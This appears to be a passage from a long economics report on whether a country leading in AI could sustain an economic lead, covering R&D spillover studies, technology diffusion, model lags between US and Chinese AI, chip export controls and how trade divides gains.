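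The table shows where the gap settles for other values of c. In the last column, the follower is the whole rest of the world, and output is assumed to rise in proportion to productivity.

| c | Leader's final productivity relative to the follower's | Final lead in years | US share of world output, starting from 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 3.4 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | 5.9 | 38% |
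| 0.04 | 3 times | 11 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 5 times | 16 | 63% |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | towards 100% |

Kokotajlo asked whether a lead shortens as progress speeds up, and in this equation it does. With c at 0.2, raising the leader's productivity growth from 10 to 50 percent a year cuts its final lead from 3.4 years to 2.4. But the leader would be 3.4 times as productive as the follower instead of 1.4 times, and the American share would reach 53 percent. So faster growth still helps the leader, though less than it would if the lead stayed the same length. This assumes that c doesn't change, but followers with good AI might well absorb techniques faster than anyone has before.

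### How much foreign research adds

The best-known attempt to measure these effects is by Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, which a journal published in 1995. They used data from 1971 to 1990 on 22 countries, all of them rich economies except for a few that were still catching up. For each country they estimated the accumulated stock of business research at home, and a foreign stock that averaged its trading partners' research, giving more weight to the partners it imported most from. They then estimated

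log F = a + α log S(home) + β log S(foreign)

where F is productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, and S is a stock of research. They found that α and β were both a little over 0.09, so a 10 percent increase in either stock went with about 0.9 percent higher productivity. Foreign research mattered most to small countries. They also calculated that trading partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies.

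Later economists challenged nearly every part of the method. Wolfgang Keller replaced the import weights with random ones and explained productivity at least as well, which suggested that trade might not be how the ideas spread. Defenders replied that his random weights were close to a simple average, and that truly random weights did much worse. Some critics used newer statistical techniques and found no significant effect of foreign research. Others argued that countries differ too much to combine in one estimate.

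Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008) review these disputes in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* and repeat the analysis with 24 countries and data up to 2004. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into the rise in productivity that goes with 10 percent more research.

| Estimate | 10% more home research | 10% more foreign research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 1971–1990 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
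| Updated, 1971–2004 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Updated, allowing for schooling | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| The same, as an average of separate estimates for each country | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Coe and colleagues take the new results to confirm the old ones. The effect of foreign research is positive in every row, but the largest estimate is more than ten times the smallest, so the "quarter" in the original paper is best treated as a rough guess.

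Shared shocks, such as a worldwide boom, can also be mistaken for the spread of ideas, because they can raise research and productivity everywhere at once. Ertur and Musolesi (2017), in *Weak and Strong Cross-Sectional Dependence*, found strong signs of such common influences. After allowing for them, they still found spillovers. Richer countries gained more than poorer ones from research in nearby countries, and smaller countries gained more than larger ones from research that reached them through trade.

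None of this work shows how fast ideas travel. The equation relates long-run levels of research and productivity, so it can't distinguish a discovery that spreads in two years from one that takes ten.

### How far ideas travel

*Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2002) estimates that between 1970 and 1995 the benefits of research fell by half with about every 1,200 kilometres of distance, though knowledge became considerably more global over the period.

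Keller's companion study, *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World’s Technology Frontier* (2001), is more useful here because it covers only rich rivals. The G-7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) did over 90 percent of the world's research at the time. Keller compared productivity in 12 manufacturing industries with research at home and in the other six countries, giving less weight to research from more distant countries. Over the whole period studied, a dollar of foreign research did as much for productivity as 74 cents of domestic research if the countries were less than 2,000 kilometres apart, and as much as 37 cents across the Atlantic. Research done in Japan had no effect on the other countries, and theirs had none on Japan.

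The figures for medium distances depend heavily on the formula. The 37 cents comes from sorting pairs of countries into three distance groups. When Keller instead assumed that the value fell by a constant percentage with each kilometre, his estimates implied that American research was worth only about 9 cents on the dollar in Britain.

The change over time matters more for the present question. Keller's estimates for the three distance groups imply the following values.

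| Distance between countries | Value of a dollar of foreign research, 1970–1982 | Value, 1983–1995 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2,000 km | $1.00 | $0.61 |
| Across the Atlantic | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| To or from Japan | about zero | $0.39 |

The middle row stays the same because this version of the estimate holds it fixed. In the version with a smooth decline, the effect of distance was strong in the first period and indistinguishable from zero in the second. Seven countries is a small sample, but distance alone seems unlikely to protect a leader from rich rivals today.

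Trade patterns accounted for most of the differences in how much technology passed between pairs of countries, while foreign investment and language skills accounted for about 15 percent each. If trade is what spreads ideas, a leading country could slow their spread by trading less, but it would also lose access to foreign research. Even the United States did only 47 percent of the G-7's manufacturing research in 1990, so isolation would have cut it off from more than half of that research.

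### Late arrival and light use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied how 25 major technologies spread across 139 countries over the past two centuries. They compared countries' adoption curves for each technology. A later start to the curve means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve after arrival means people use it less intensively. For example, a country might get its first tractors soon after everyone else but never have many per farm.

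The table shows the figures Latham-Proença reports for how long technologies took to reach countries after being invented. The fast and slow columns are for the countries a tenth of the way in from each end of the range.

| Technology | Average delay after invention | Fast countries | Slow countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | 6 years | 3 | 9 |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 11 | 17 |
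| Mobile phones | 14 years | 11 | 19 |
| All 25 technologies | 42 years | 8 | 82 |

Rich countries also had to wait for inventions to become useful products, so the gap between fast and slow countries measures lead time better than the average delay does. That gap was six to eight years for the three digital technologies and 74 years across all 25 technologies.

While these delays shrank, countries diverged in how intensively they used technologies. Once a technology had arrived, countries outside the West used it 47 percent as intensively as Western countries on average, and countries near the top of the range used it about eight times as intensively as those near the bottom. Comin and Mestieri find that delays explain much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use explains the divergence in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed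 80 percent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to the changes in delays and intensity together.

In an automated economy, automating less fully could matter more than automating later. Latham-Proença's ten-year delay includes a few years to allow for lighter use, but he acknowledges that a permanent shortfall is different, because a country that never automates as fully gets a permanently smaller boost to growth instead of the same boost later. If the United States automated fully and grew at his 18 percent a year, while everyone else automated only three quarters of the tasks humans still do and grew at 12.1 percent, the American share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in about 19 years and keep rising, even if they all started together.

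### Why a published idea can still travel slowly

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to tell from a machine's sound that it needs adjusting. It usually spreads when people work together or change jobs. Gaspar and Osawa reviewed the evidence and found that incremental improvements tend to stay local because they depend on this sort of knowledge. Major breakthroughs spread further because inventors usually publish or patent them. So a rival might learn the principle of a new robot quickly but take years to match the many small improvements that make it cheap to produce.

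AI could weaken or strengthen this protection. An AI system that runs a factory might record everything it learns, turning tacit knowledge into something its owner can copy to every other plant. But competitors could no longer get that knowledge by hiring the factory's experienced workers.

A country also needs absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise a useful outside idea, understand it and apply it. Education and domestic research contribute to it. Coe and colleagues found that countries with better universities, and those where it was easier to do business, gained more from foreign research. Countries with strong patent protection also gained more, perhaps because foreign firms were more willing to sell or license their technology there.

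South Korea shows how quickly absorptive capacity can grow. Between 1971 and 2004, its average schooling rose from about 5 years to almost 11, and it built up a large stock of business research from almost nothing. Its productivity more than tripled, while American productivity rose by about a third. Much else in Korea changed too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of schooling, but a country that starts far behind can evidently catch up fast if it invests in the ability to learn.

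Finally, most designs are useless without complementary investment in the things needed to put them to work. In Romer's example, a second disk-drive factory still costs $10 million even though the design already exists. Expensive loans and unreliable electricity delay automation in poor countries, and Latham-Proença adds that scarce foreign currency and a lack of engineers do too. Very high returns would speed up adoption where firms had lacked only a reason to adopt, as French manufacturers did with the spinning jenny. They would help less where power or skills were missing, or where the world's robot makers sold to high-wage countries first.

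### Rich rivals and poor countries

Rich rivals have most of what they need to copy quickly, and so does China, which Keller's data did not cover. Their own AI systems might also be able to figure out how a published design or an imported machine works. Their c in the catch-up equation should therefore be high. The remaining delay would come mainly from building factories and from whatever the leader kept secret.

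Access to the designs would help poor countries less. Even if the leader published everything, poor countries would still have to pay for robots and power stations, and history suggests they would use the new machines much less intensively than rich countries. Latham-Proença cites early evidence of this from an IMF analysis of data from Windows computers. It found that the use of AI language models already lags substantially in poorer countries.

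## Could the leader in AI keep its techniques to itself?

The leader in AI could probably keep its best techniques to itself for months, but not for years. Since 2023, the best Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average. The value of such a short lead depends on how fast the leader is progressing at the time. Davidson and Kokotajlo debated this after Davidson's essay came out, and they agreed on more by the end.

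### Can people copy fast enough?

Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects countries behind the leader to get plenty of clues about its techniques. It seems unrealistic to him to stop another country from obtaining a few robots or phones and taking them apart. He also expects AI to speed up copying at least as much as invention, because copiers have a working example to start from.

Kokotajlo replied that the engineers taking the robot apart would still be human. If the leader were progressing a hundred times faster than people can, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. He also thought people couldn't copy many of the products, because they wouldn't understand them or couldn't reproduce a delicate manufacturing process.

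Kokotajlo was picturing followers with no advanced AI, while Davidson assumed their AI was not far behind the leader's. Kokotajlo agreed that if countries such as Germany, France and Brazil had their own workforce of superhuman AI, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold too.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the leader progresses at 100 times the human pace and that unaided engineers would need a year to copy one of its products.

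| Copiers' speed, compared with unaided people | Time to finish the copy | Leader's progress in that time, in years at the human pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same speed | 1 year | 100 years |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 50 times | 1 week | 2 years |
| 100 times | 4 days | 1 year |

The copy is worthless in the first row, but in the last row it is no more out of date than a copy human engineers would make of a human inventor's work. So the dispute is largely about how good the followers' AI would be.

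Kokotajlo thinks a six-month delay would leave followers far behind. In his *AI 2027* scenario, when the leader's research on AI methods is running at 100 times the human pace, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that six months could be a huge gap during such a fast takeoff, comparing it to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. German firms relying on Chinese AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But these numbers come from a scenario that assumes the speed in dispute.

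Followers might also be able to rent the leader's AI. If one American company developed both the AI and the products, it would have a strong reason to stop German customers from using the AI to copy those products. If several companies sold equally good AI, German firms could probably find one willing to help. An AI company could also instruct its systems to refuse such work, but Davidson leaves open whether that would stop the copying.

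### Are the factories growing before followers catch up?

Davidson argues that if software stops improving rapidly while robots and factories still have years of growth ahead, a country six months behind will soon have AI about as good as the leader's and can take part in most of that growth. Kokotajlo conceded that trailing countries could then catch up or nearly catch up.

He thinks industrial growth would instead start while software was still improving, and would be so fast that the leader would have more than half of world output by the time its rivals had comparable AI. Davidson agreed that a leader that got that far could outgrow the rest of the world.

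If other countries' output stayed constant, the United States would have to double its output about every four months to reach half of world output in six months. That is roughly three times as fast as either Davidson or Binder estimates. The limited evidence about factories therefore favours Davidson.

Kokotajlo answered that superhuman AI might not need ordinary factories. He put the chance at more than 5 but less than 50 percent that AI would design molecule-sized machines and have laboratories around the world build them in under three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. Kokotajlo also suggested that the leader might use its lead of a few months to sabotage its rivals' AI projects, which Davidson considered Kokotajlo's strongest argument. Sabotage might well work, but the leader would no longer be winning by growth alone.

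### How far behind are followers now?

Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many measures of capability. Since 2023, the top-scoring model has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's top models were several months or more behind.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are also close to the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an estimate from October 2025. The gap in capability was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

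These figures are less precise than they look. The four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on the index, but Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The frontier may have been moving faster in 2026, or the difference may come from the method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's model rarely matches the score of an earlier model from the leader exactly. The estimated delay therefore depends on whether one compares the follower's model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

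Test scores can make the gap look smaller still. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. This is consistent with a delay of several months, because a few percent on a test may represent months of work, especially near the top of the scale.

All of these estimates compare released models, so a company with a much better unreleased model has a longer lead than they show. American companies have also been selling their models around the world and publishing a good deal about them. The delay of four to seven months arose without much effort at secrecy, and a determined effort could probably lengthen it.

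### How research methods get out

The clearest recent case of copying is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Davidson describes R1 as copying and improving on American training techniques.

He thinks OpenAI's announcement alone made o1 much easier to reproduce. The announcement included a graph of how the model's performance rose as it used more computing power to answer. Competitors could see from the graph that the approach worked and that more computing power would improve its results, although the graph didn't explain how to train such a model. A research team that knows this can stop exploring alternatives and concentrate on making one approach work.

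Selling access to a model also gives away information. A competitor can send it a large number of problems, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. If the answers include the intermediate steps, the new model can learn the method as well as the results. The competitor doesn't need spies or access to the original model's files. The seller can limit this by watching for suspicious customers or hiding the steps, but customers will only pay for useful answers, and a competitor can still train on those.

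Workers also take techniques with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that no country is likely to hold a lasting lead in AI, cites a survey in which a third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. As Kokotajlo argues, techniques would spread much less this way if research were automated.

A leader could also stop announcing its work. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagined the leading AI companies becoming secretive and living for about five years on money from investors, parent companies or governments. His example was DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. This plan seems possible for a single project, though most companies would give up a lot of income. Such secrecy would have kept the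 o1 graph from being published, so it would block the kind of copying that has the best evidence.

### What a stolen model is worth

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, so a thief can match the developer's use of that model almost immediately. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and other developers soon built a family of models based on it.

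Today, someone who steals a model's weights doesn't learn how to train the next one, and the leader soon moves ahead again. If AI did the research, the thief would have a copy of the leader's AI researchers and could use them to develop the next model. Automating research would therefore leave fewer people who could leak secrets but make a single theft far more damaging. Kokotajlo expects a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack, and Davidson agreed that hacking would decline.

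The United States has tried legal controls on models as well as chips. A framework issued in January 2025 was the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The government rescinded it that May, before its main requirements took effect.

In June 2026 the government went further and required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because someone had found a way around the safety guardrails that exposed the models' full hacking abilities. The order initially covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. On 26 June the government exempted them and some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, the more specialised model, and international access to Fable resumed on 1 July. So a government can cut off the rest of the world quickly, but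 this cut-off was largely over within weeks, and it was meant to prevent misuse, not to preserve an economic lead.

### Know-how in making physical goods

Manufacturing know-how spreads much more slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo uses this case to show that a country can keep its lead even if its secrets leak.

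Computer chips are the best current example. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to the Hudson Institute. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. China is months behind in models but years behind in the chips that run them.

Much of what companies like ASML know isn't in any file a hacker could reach. Davidson notes that they keep sensitive data on machines with no internet connection, and the rest is in their employees' heads. This protects established chipmakers from countries that lead in AI as well as those that are behind. When Kokotajlo suggested that a superhuman AI could steal ASML's data, Davidson doubted that it would work.

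Manufacturing know-how in general may spread faster than it has in chipmaking, where the United States and its allies have deliberately kept equipment from China. A rival could probably learn more by taking apart a robot than by taking apart a chip. But if robot factories depend on similarly scarce machines and experience, the leader could keep an advantage in production long after its AI methods became widely known.

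### Where chip export controls stand

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. It then partly loosened them. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January lets companies apply to sell chips to China that are in the same class as Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not Nvidia's best. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

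By 11 May the government had approved the sale of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell. That figure comes from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported in July that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

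The US government has been closing gaps in the rules. In May it clarified that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Chinese firms could still rent chips in other countries' data centres, so a rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve them to identify their end users. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Congress may go further. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three more export control measures to the annual defence bill.

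### How much delay the controls cause

It is hard to say how many months the controls have added to China's delay. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, just after the first broad controls, so it doesn't show how long the delay was before them. The delay also depends on money, talent and what American companies publish. Chan attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power partly to the controls and partly to a lack of capital.

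The controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues. They have also given Chinese developers a reason to write more efficient software and train models that need less computing power.

Some of the restrictions were easy to get around. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how developers could make up for weaker chips by using very many of them, which was inefficient but worked. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese manufacturers from getting below 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). Smuggling is also reportedly widespread, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

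*Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that chip controls do little to preserve a lasting advantage. Part of its evidence is a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign the controls had hindered innovation at affected firms. But innovation at chip companies is a poor measure of how far behind Chinese AI is, and it doesn't show how many good chips Chinese AI developers can get.

The strongest evidence that the controls matter is a Council on Foreign Relations forecast of computing power. It makes the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output and quality are rising faster. China's actual shortage is smaller than this gap suggests, because its companies also use imported, smuggled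 and rented chips. The 879,868 chips approved by May outnumber the 800,000 that Huawei is assumed to have made in 2025.

A shortage of chips could hold back a follower even if its models were only a few months behind. If two countries had equally good AI but one had a tenth of the computing power, that country could run only a tenth as many AI researchers and engineers. Epoch AI's index compares the best models, so it would show no gap between the two countries. The shortage of chips is probably a better argument for the controls than the delay in models, because the follower can't make up for it by reading papers or imitating outputs.

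The Internet Governance Project (2026), which criticizes the controls, says the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it. According to Brookings, the value of a delay depends on how close superintelligence is. If it is near, an extra six months could cover the period when the leader pulls away. If it is decades off, China has time to build its own chip industry, and American companies will have given up one of their largest markets.

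## How would trade divide the gains?

Trade would pass part of the leader's gains on to its customers, because a country has to lower its prices to sell far more of its goods. The leader's share of world income would therefore rise less than its share of physical output. The size of the gap depends mainly on how easily buyers can switch between the leader's goods and those of other countries.

### What a hundredfold increase is worth

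Suppose the leader makes only software and the rest of the world makes only food. If the leader produces 100 times as much software while harvests stay the same, software gets cheaper relative to food. The leader's terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, therefore get worse.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far the price has to fall. If σ is 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of the leader's goods makes buyers want about 2 percent more of them relative to other goods. Let Q be the leader's output divided by the rest of the world's, and P the price of its goods divided by the price of theirs, with both set to 1 at the start. Then

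Q = P^(−σ), and so P = Q^(−1/σ)

The leader's income relative to the rest of the world's is price times quantity:

P × Q = Q^(1 − 1/σ)

The table shows what happens when the leader's relative output rises a hundredfold, assuming that the leader starts with a quarter of world income, other countries' output stays constant and people everywhere buy the same mix of goods. Purchasing power is the amount of that mix an income can buy. When prices change this much, measured purchasing power depends heavily on the choice of price index.

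| σ | Relative price of the leader's goods | Leader's relative income | Leader's purchasing power | Others' purchasing power | Leader's share of world income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% of the old price | unchanged | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 10 times | 33 times | 3.3 times | 77% |
| 4 | 32% | 32 times | 65 times | 2.1 times | 91% |
| no limit (identical goods) | unchanged | 100 times | 100 times | unchanged | 97% |

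When σ is 1, the price of the leader's output falls as fast as the quantity rises, so its income does not rise relative to other countries'. When σ is 2, the leader gets most of the world's income, but the rest of the world can buy 3.3 times as much as before without producing more.

Falling prices also delay the milestones given at the start of the report. With σ at 2, a gap of 16 percentage points in output growth becomes a gap of 8 points in income growth. The United States would need 14 years instead of 7 to reach half of world income, and 41 instead of 21 to reach 90 percent. To reach 90 percent, it would have to raise its relative output 729-fold, compared with 81-fold if σ were 4.

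The formula treats all output as tradable, but countries use most of their output at home. The leading country could build vast amounts of housing for its own people without lowering its export prices. But it couldn't trade that housing for imports, so the housing would add little to its power over other countries.

### Growth that makes a country poorer

If σ is below 1, the leader's relative income falls as its output grows. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in output would cut its relative income to a hundredth of its earlier level and its purchasing power by 98 percent. In *Immiserizing Growth* (1958), the economist Jagdish Bhagwati works out when something like this could happen, using a model with two countries and two goods where only one country grows. He finds the fall in export prices that would exactly cancel the benefit of growth, then asks whether the growing country would still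 want more imports than foreigners would supply at those prices. If so, the price of imports must rise further, and growth leaves the country worse off.

Growth is more likely to leave the country worse off if it makes few substitutes for its imports and if its consumers and producers respond little to prices. But this outcome also requires either that foreign demand be inelastic, so that foreigners spend less in total when the country's exports get cheaper, or that growth shrink the industries that compete with imports. Those industries can shrink when another industry becomes more productive and draws away their workers and equipment.

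When economists discuss growth that leaves a country worse off, they often have in mind a developing country that expands its traditional exports while foreign demand is weak. But *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) also describes a case from Paul Samuelson in which a growing industrial country loses because of its trading partner's policy.

A country that led in AI would be most exposed to Bhagwati's problem if it automated software and office services but little else. Full automation would also expand the industries that compete with imports, which makes an outright loss much less likely. Either way, a government that controlled exports could avoid the loss by selling less abroad.

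### Trade as a brake on the fastest country

In the simplest fully automated economy, output is proportional to the stock of machines, so a country that invests more than others can grow faster forever. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) starts with economies of this kind and shows that trade changes the result.

Each country in their model makes its own set of products and trades them for other countries' products. If one country builds up machines faster than average, its export prices fall. Each extra machine then earns less relative to the cost of building another, and investment slows. Other countries get better prices for their exports, so they invest more. Eventually all countries grow at the same rate. Those that save more or have better technology remain richer, but their lead stops growing.

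Acemoglu and Ventura use this to explain why income gaps between countries changed little between 1960 and 1990. The standard deviation of the logarithm of income per worker, a measure of how spread out incomes are, was 0.96 in 1960 and 1.06 in 1990. In their model, even a small amount of trade equalises long-run growth rates.

A stable lead can still be enormous. Suppose one country needs half as many inputs as another to build a machine, and the two are otherwise identical. The model's equations imply that its relative income settles at

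2^((σ − 1)/τ)

where τ is the share of traded products in the cost of making final goods. If τ is a quarter and σ is 2, the country ends up with 16 times the other's income. Applied to the American starting ratio of 1 to 3, the same advantage would give the United States about 84 percent of world income. So trade can stop a country from pulling away indefinitely and still leave it with economic hegemony. The model also rules out investment between countries, which could move machines to wherever they earned most.

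Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that when a country grows 1 percentage point faster by accumulating capital, its terms of trade worsen by 0.6 points. In the two-country formula, this corresponds to a σ of about 1.7 if growth is measured in physical output and 2.7 if it is measured in income. A hundredfold rise in relative output would then multiply the leader's relative income by 6 or 18, taking the American share to 68 or 86 percent. But the estimate comes from ordinary differences in growth, and buyers might respond differently to a hundredfold increase.

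### New products and market power

The leader's export prices need not fall as much if it makes new products instead of more of its existing ones. Suppose σ is 2 between any two products and the leader increases its output a hundredfold by making ten times as many kinds of product and ten times as much of each. Its relative income would rise about 32 times, compared with 10 times if it only made more of its existing products, because it could sell each new product without pushing down the price of the old ones. An AI leader that kept inventing drugs and materials would therefore earn much more than one that only produced existing software more cheaply. Acemoglu and Ventura find that falling export prices still make countries' growth rates converge in the long run, even when countries choose how many products to make.

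The leader could also keep prices up by restricting sales. If many of its firms compete, they pass lower costs on to foreign buyers. But a single seller would do best by charging about twice its costs if σ is 2, and about a third more than its costs if σ is 4. A government can achieve a similar effect by taxing exports. Every country in Acemoglu and Ventura's model has some power of this kind, but the countries would do better if they agreed not to use it than if they all used it.

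### What Britain earned from cotton

British cotton is a useful test because new machines cut costs sharply in an industry that came to dominate the world market. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) reports that the relative price of a standard piece of printing cloth fell to about a fifth of its early-1780s level by the late 1820s. Britain's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850.

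Between 1815 and 1840, British output and exports of cotton textiles grew more than fivefold, while their price roughly halved relative to imports. Britain therefore sold five times as much cloth for about two and a half times as many foreign goods. If nothing else had affected demand, this would put σ at about 2.3, within the range implied by Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate. The true σ was probably lower, because foreign markets were also growing for other reasons.

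Harley concludes that British consumers gained very little from Britain's cloth exports, because they would have had cheap cloth at home without them. British mills could expand without their costs rising much, and competition made them sell abroad at the same low prices. In the simplest version of his argument, foreign customers get the whole benefit of replacing foreign textile production with British production. Some British workers probably gained, since expanding mills helped to raise men's wages in the north of England, but many women lost their income from hand spinning.

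Cotton exports also earned too little to pay for the extra food that Britain's growing population needed, so industries that the new machines had barely changed had to export more too.

Britain may have used its market power by accident. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, left foreigners with less British money to spend on British goods. This reduced British exports, which may have kept textile prices higher. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued that by repealing the laws, Britain may have benefited its foreign customers at its own expense. Harley doubts that the effect was large, because the laws probably reduced exports mainly in industries where Britain had many competitors.

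### How Britain came to depend on trade

Trade was important to Britain despite the low prices for its cloth. *The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) uses an eight-industry model of Britain, North America (including the Caribbean) and the rest of the world. It simulates the loss of a trading partner by cutting that partner's land, labour and capital to a twentieth of their actual levels.

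| Trading partner removed | Fall in British living standards, 1760s | Fall in British living standards, 1850s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Rest of the world | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Both | 3.3% | 27.5% |

In the 1850s, losing both trading partners would have hurt Britain far more than the two separate losses added together, because each partner could replace much of what the other supplied. With neither, British wages and profits would have fallen by more than a third, while rents would have risen as farmland became scarcer.

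The size of the loss is disputed. Harley had estimated that self-sufficiency in 1860 would have cost only about 6 percent of national income. Clark and colleagues could get a result that low only by assuming that foreign and British products were almost interchangeable in a sector made up largely of things that weren't traded. When they assumed that other imports were much easier to replace, the loss was usually still at least 15 percent.

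They also tested why Britain had become so dependent on trade. They took the economy of the 1760s and added the productivity gains of the next 90 years, which were concentrated in a few industries such as cotton. This raised the cost of losing trade from 3.3 to 9.4 percent. When they gave every industry the same productivity gain instead, the cost hardly changed. Growth in population and capital, with no more land, raised it to 18.3 percent on its own, and to about a third when combined with the uneven productivity gains.

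An AI leader that automated only office work would be in a position like Britain's, with a huge surplus of a few products and a growing need for everything else. Full automation would improve most industries at once, so it should add much less to the leader's dependence on trade, except where the leader needed foreign land or raw materials.

Without overseas trade, Britain would have gained far less from industrialisation. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008), in *Made in America?*, calculated that British income per person would have risen by 5 percent between the 1760s and the 1850s instead of 45 percent. This is compatible with Harley's argument, because Britain badly needed foreign food and materials even though each extra piece of cloth bought fewer of them.

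### AI advice and foreign factories

AI advice can make existing factories more productive anywhere in the world, so it is useful in more places than a shipment of cloth. In Davidson's example, American AI guides German robot makers. Production would then stay in Germany, because the first generation of robots would build the next generation there.

How trade divided the gains would depend heavily on competition between AI companies. Forethought suggests that a single American company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the benefit, whereas if several companies competed, most of it might go to the German manufacturers.

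Suppose a German factory adds €100 million of value a year and AI advice could raise this to €300 million. A monopolist could charge almost €200 million, since the factory would still be slightly better off. If several companies offered equally good advice, the fee would fall towards the cost of running the AI. If that cost were €5 million, the factory would keep about €195 million of the gain.

The fee pays for an American export, so it also adds to American GDP and reduces the value added in Germany. Although all the physical work took place in Germany, about two thirds of the €300 million would count as American output at the monopoly price, compared with almost none at the competitive price.

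A company with the best AI could charge only for its advantage over the next best. If its model could raise a factory's value added to €300 million, and a free model a few months older could raise it to €250 million, the company could charge at most €50 million. Today's short lead over open models therefore limits what American companies can earn abroad. The limit would matter less if AI progressed very fast, because a few months could then make a much larger difference to what the factory could do.

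Germany's factories are valuable in this example because AI advice is plentiful and factories are scarce. Once robots could build new factories quickly, German manufacturers would face many more competitors and lose much of their bargaining power.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

ASML has a much stronger position than an ordinary factory because no other company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The most it could charge is roughly what the leader would lose by making its own replacement. If the machines added $1 trillion a year to the leader's output and a replacement took two years, the leader would be willing to pay up to about $2 trillion, plus what it saved by not developing the replacement. If AI cut the delay to six months, the lost output would fall to $500 billion. Faster growth would push the limit back up, because the leader would lose more output in each month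 without chips. ASML would also lose out if there were no deal, since it would earn nothing from the leader.

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. He imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand better terms. This figure is only an illustration, and the loss would probably differ between countries. If the leader lacked chipmaking machines and the other countries had them, its output might fall much further than theirs.

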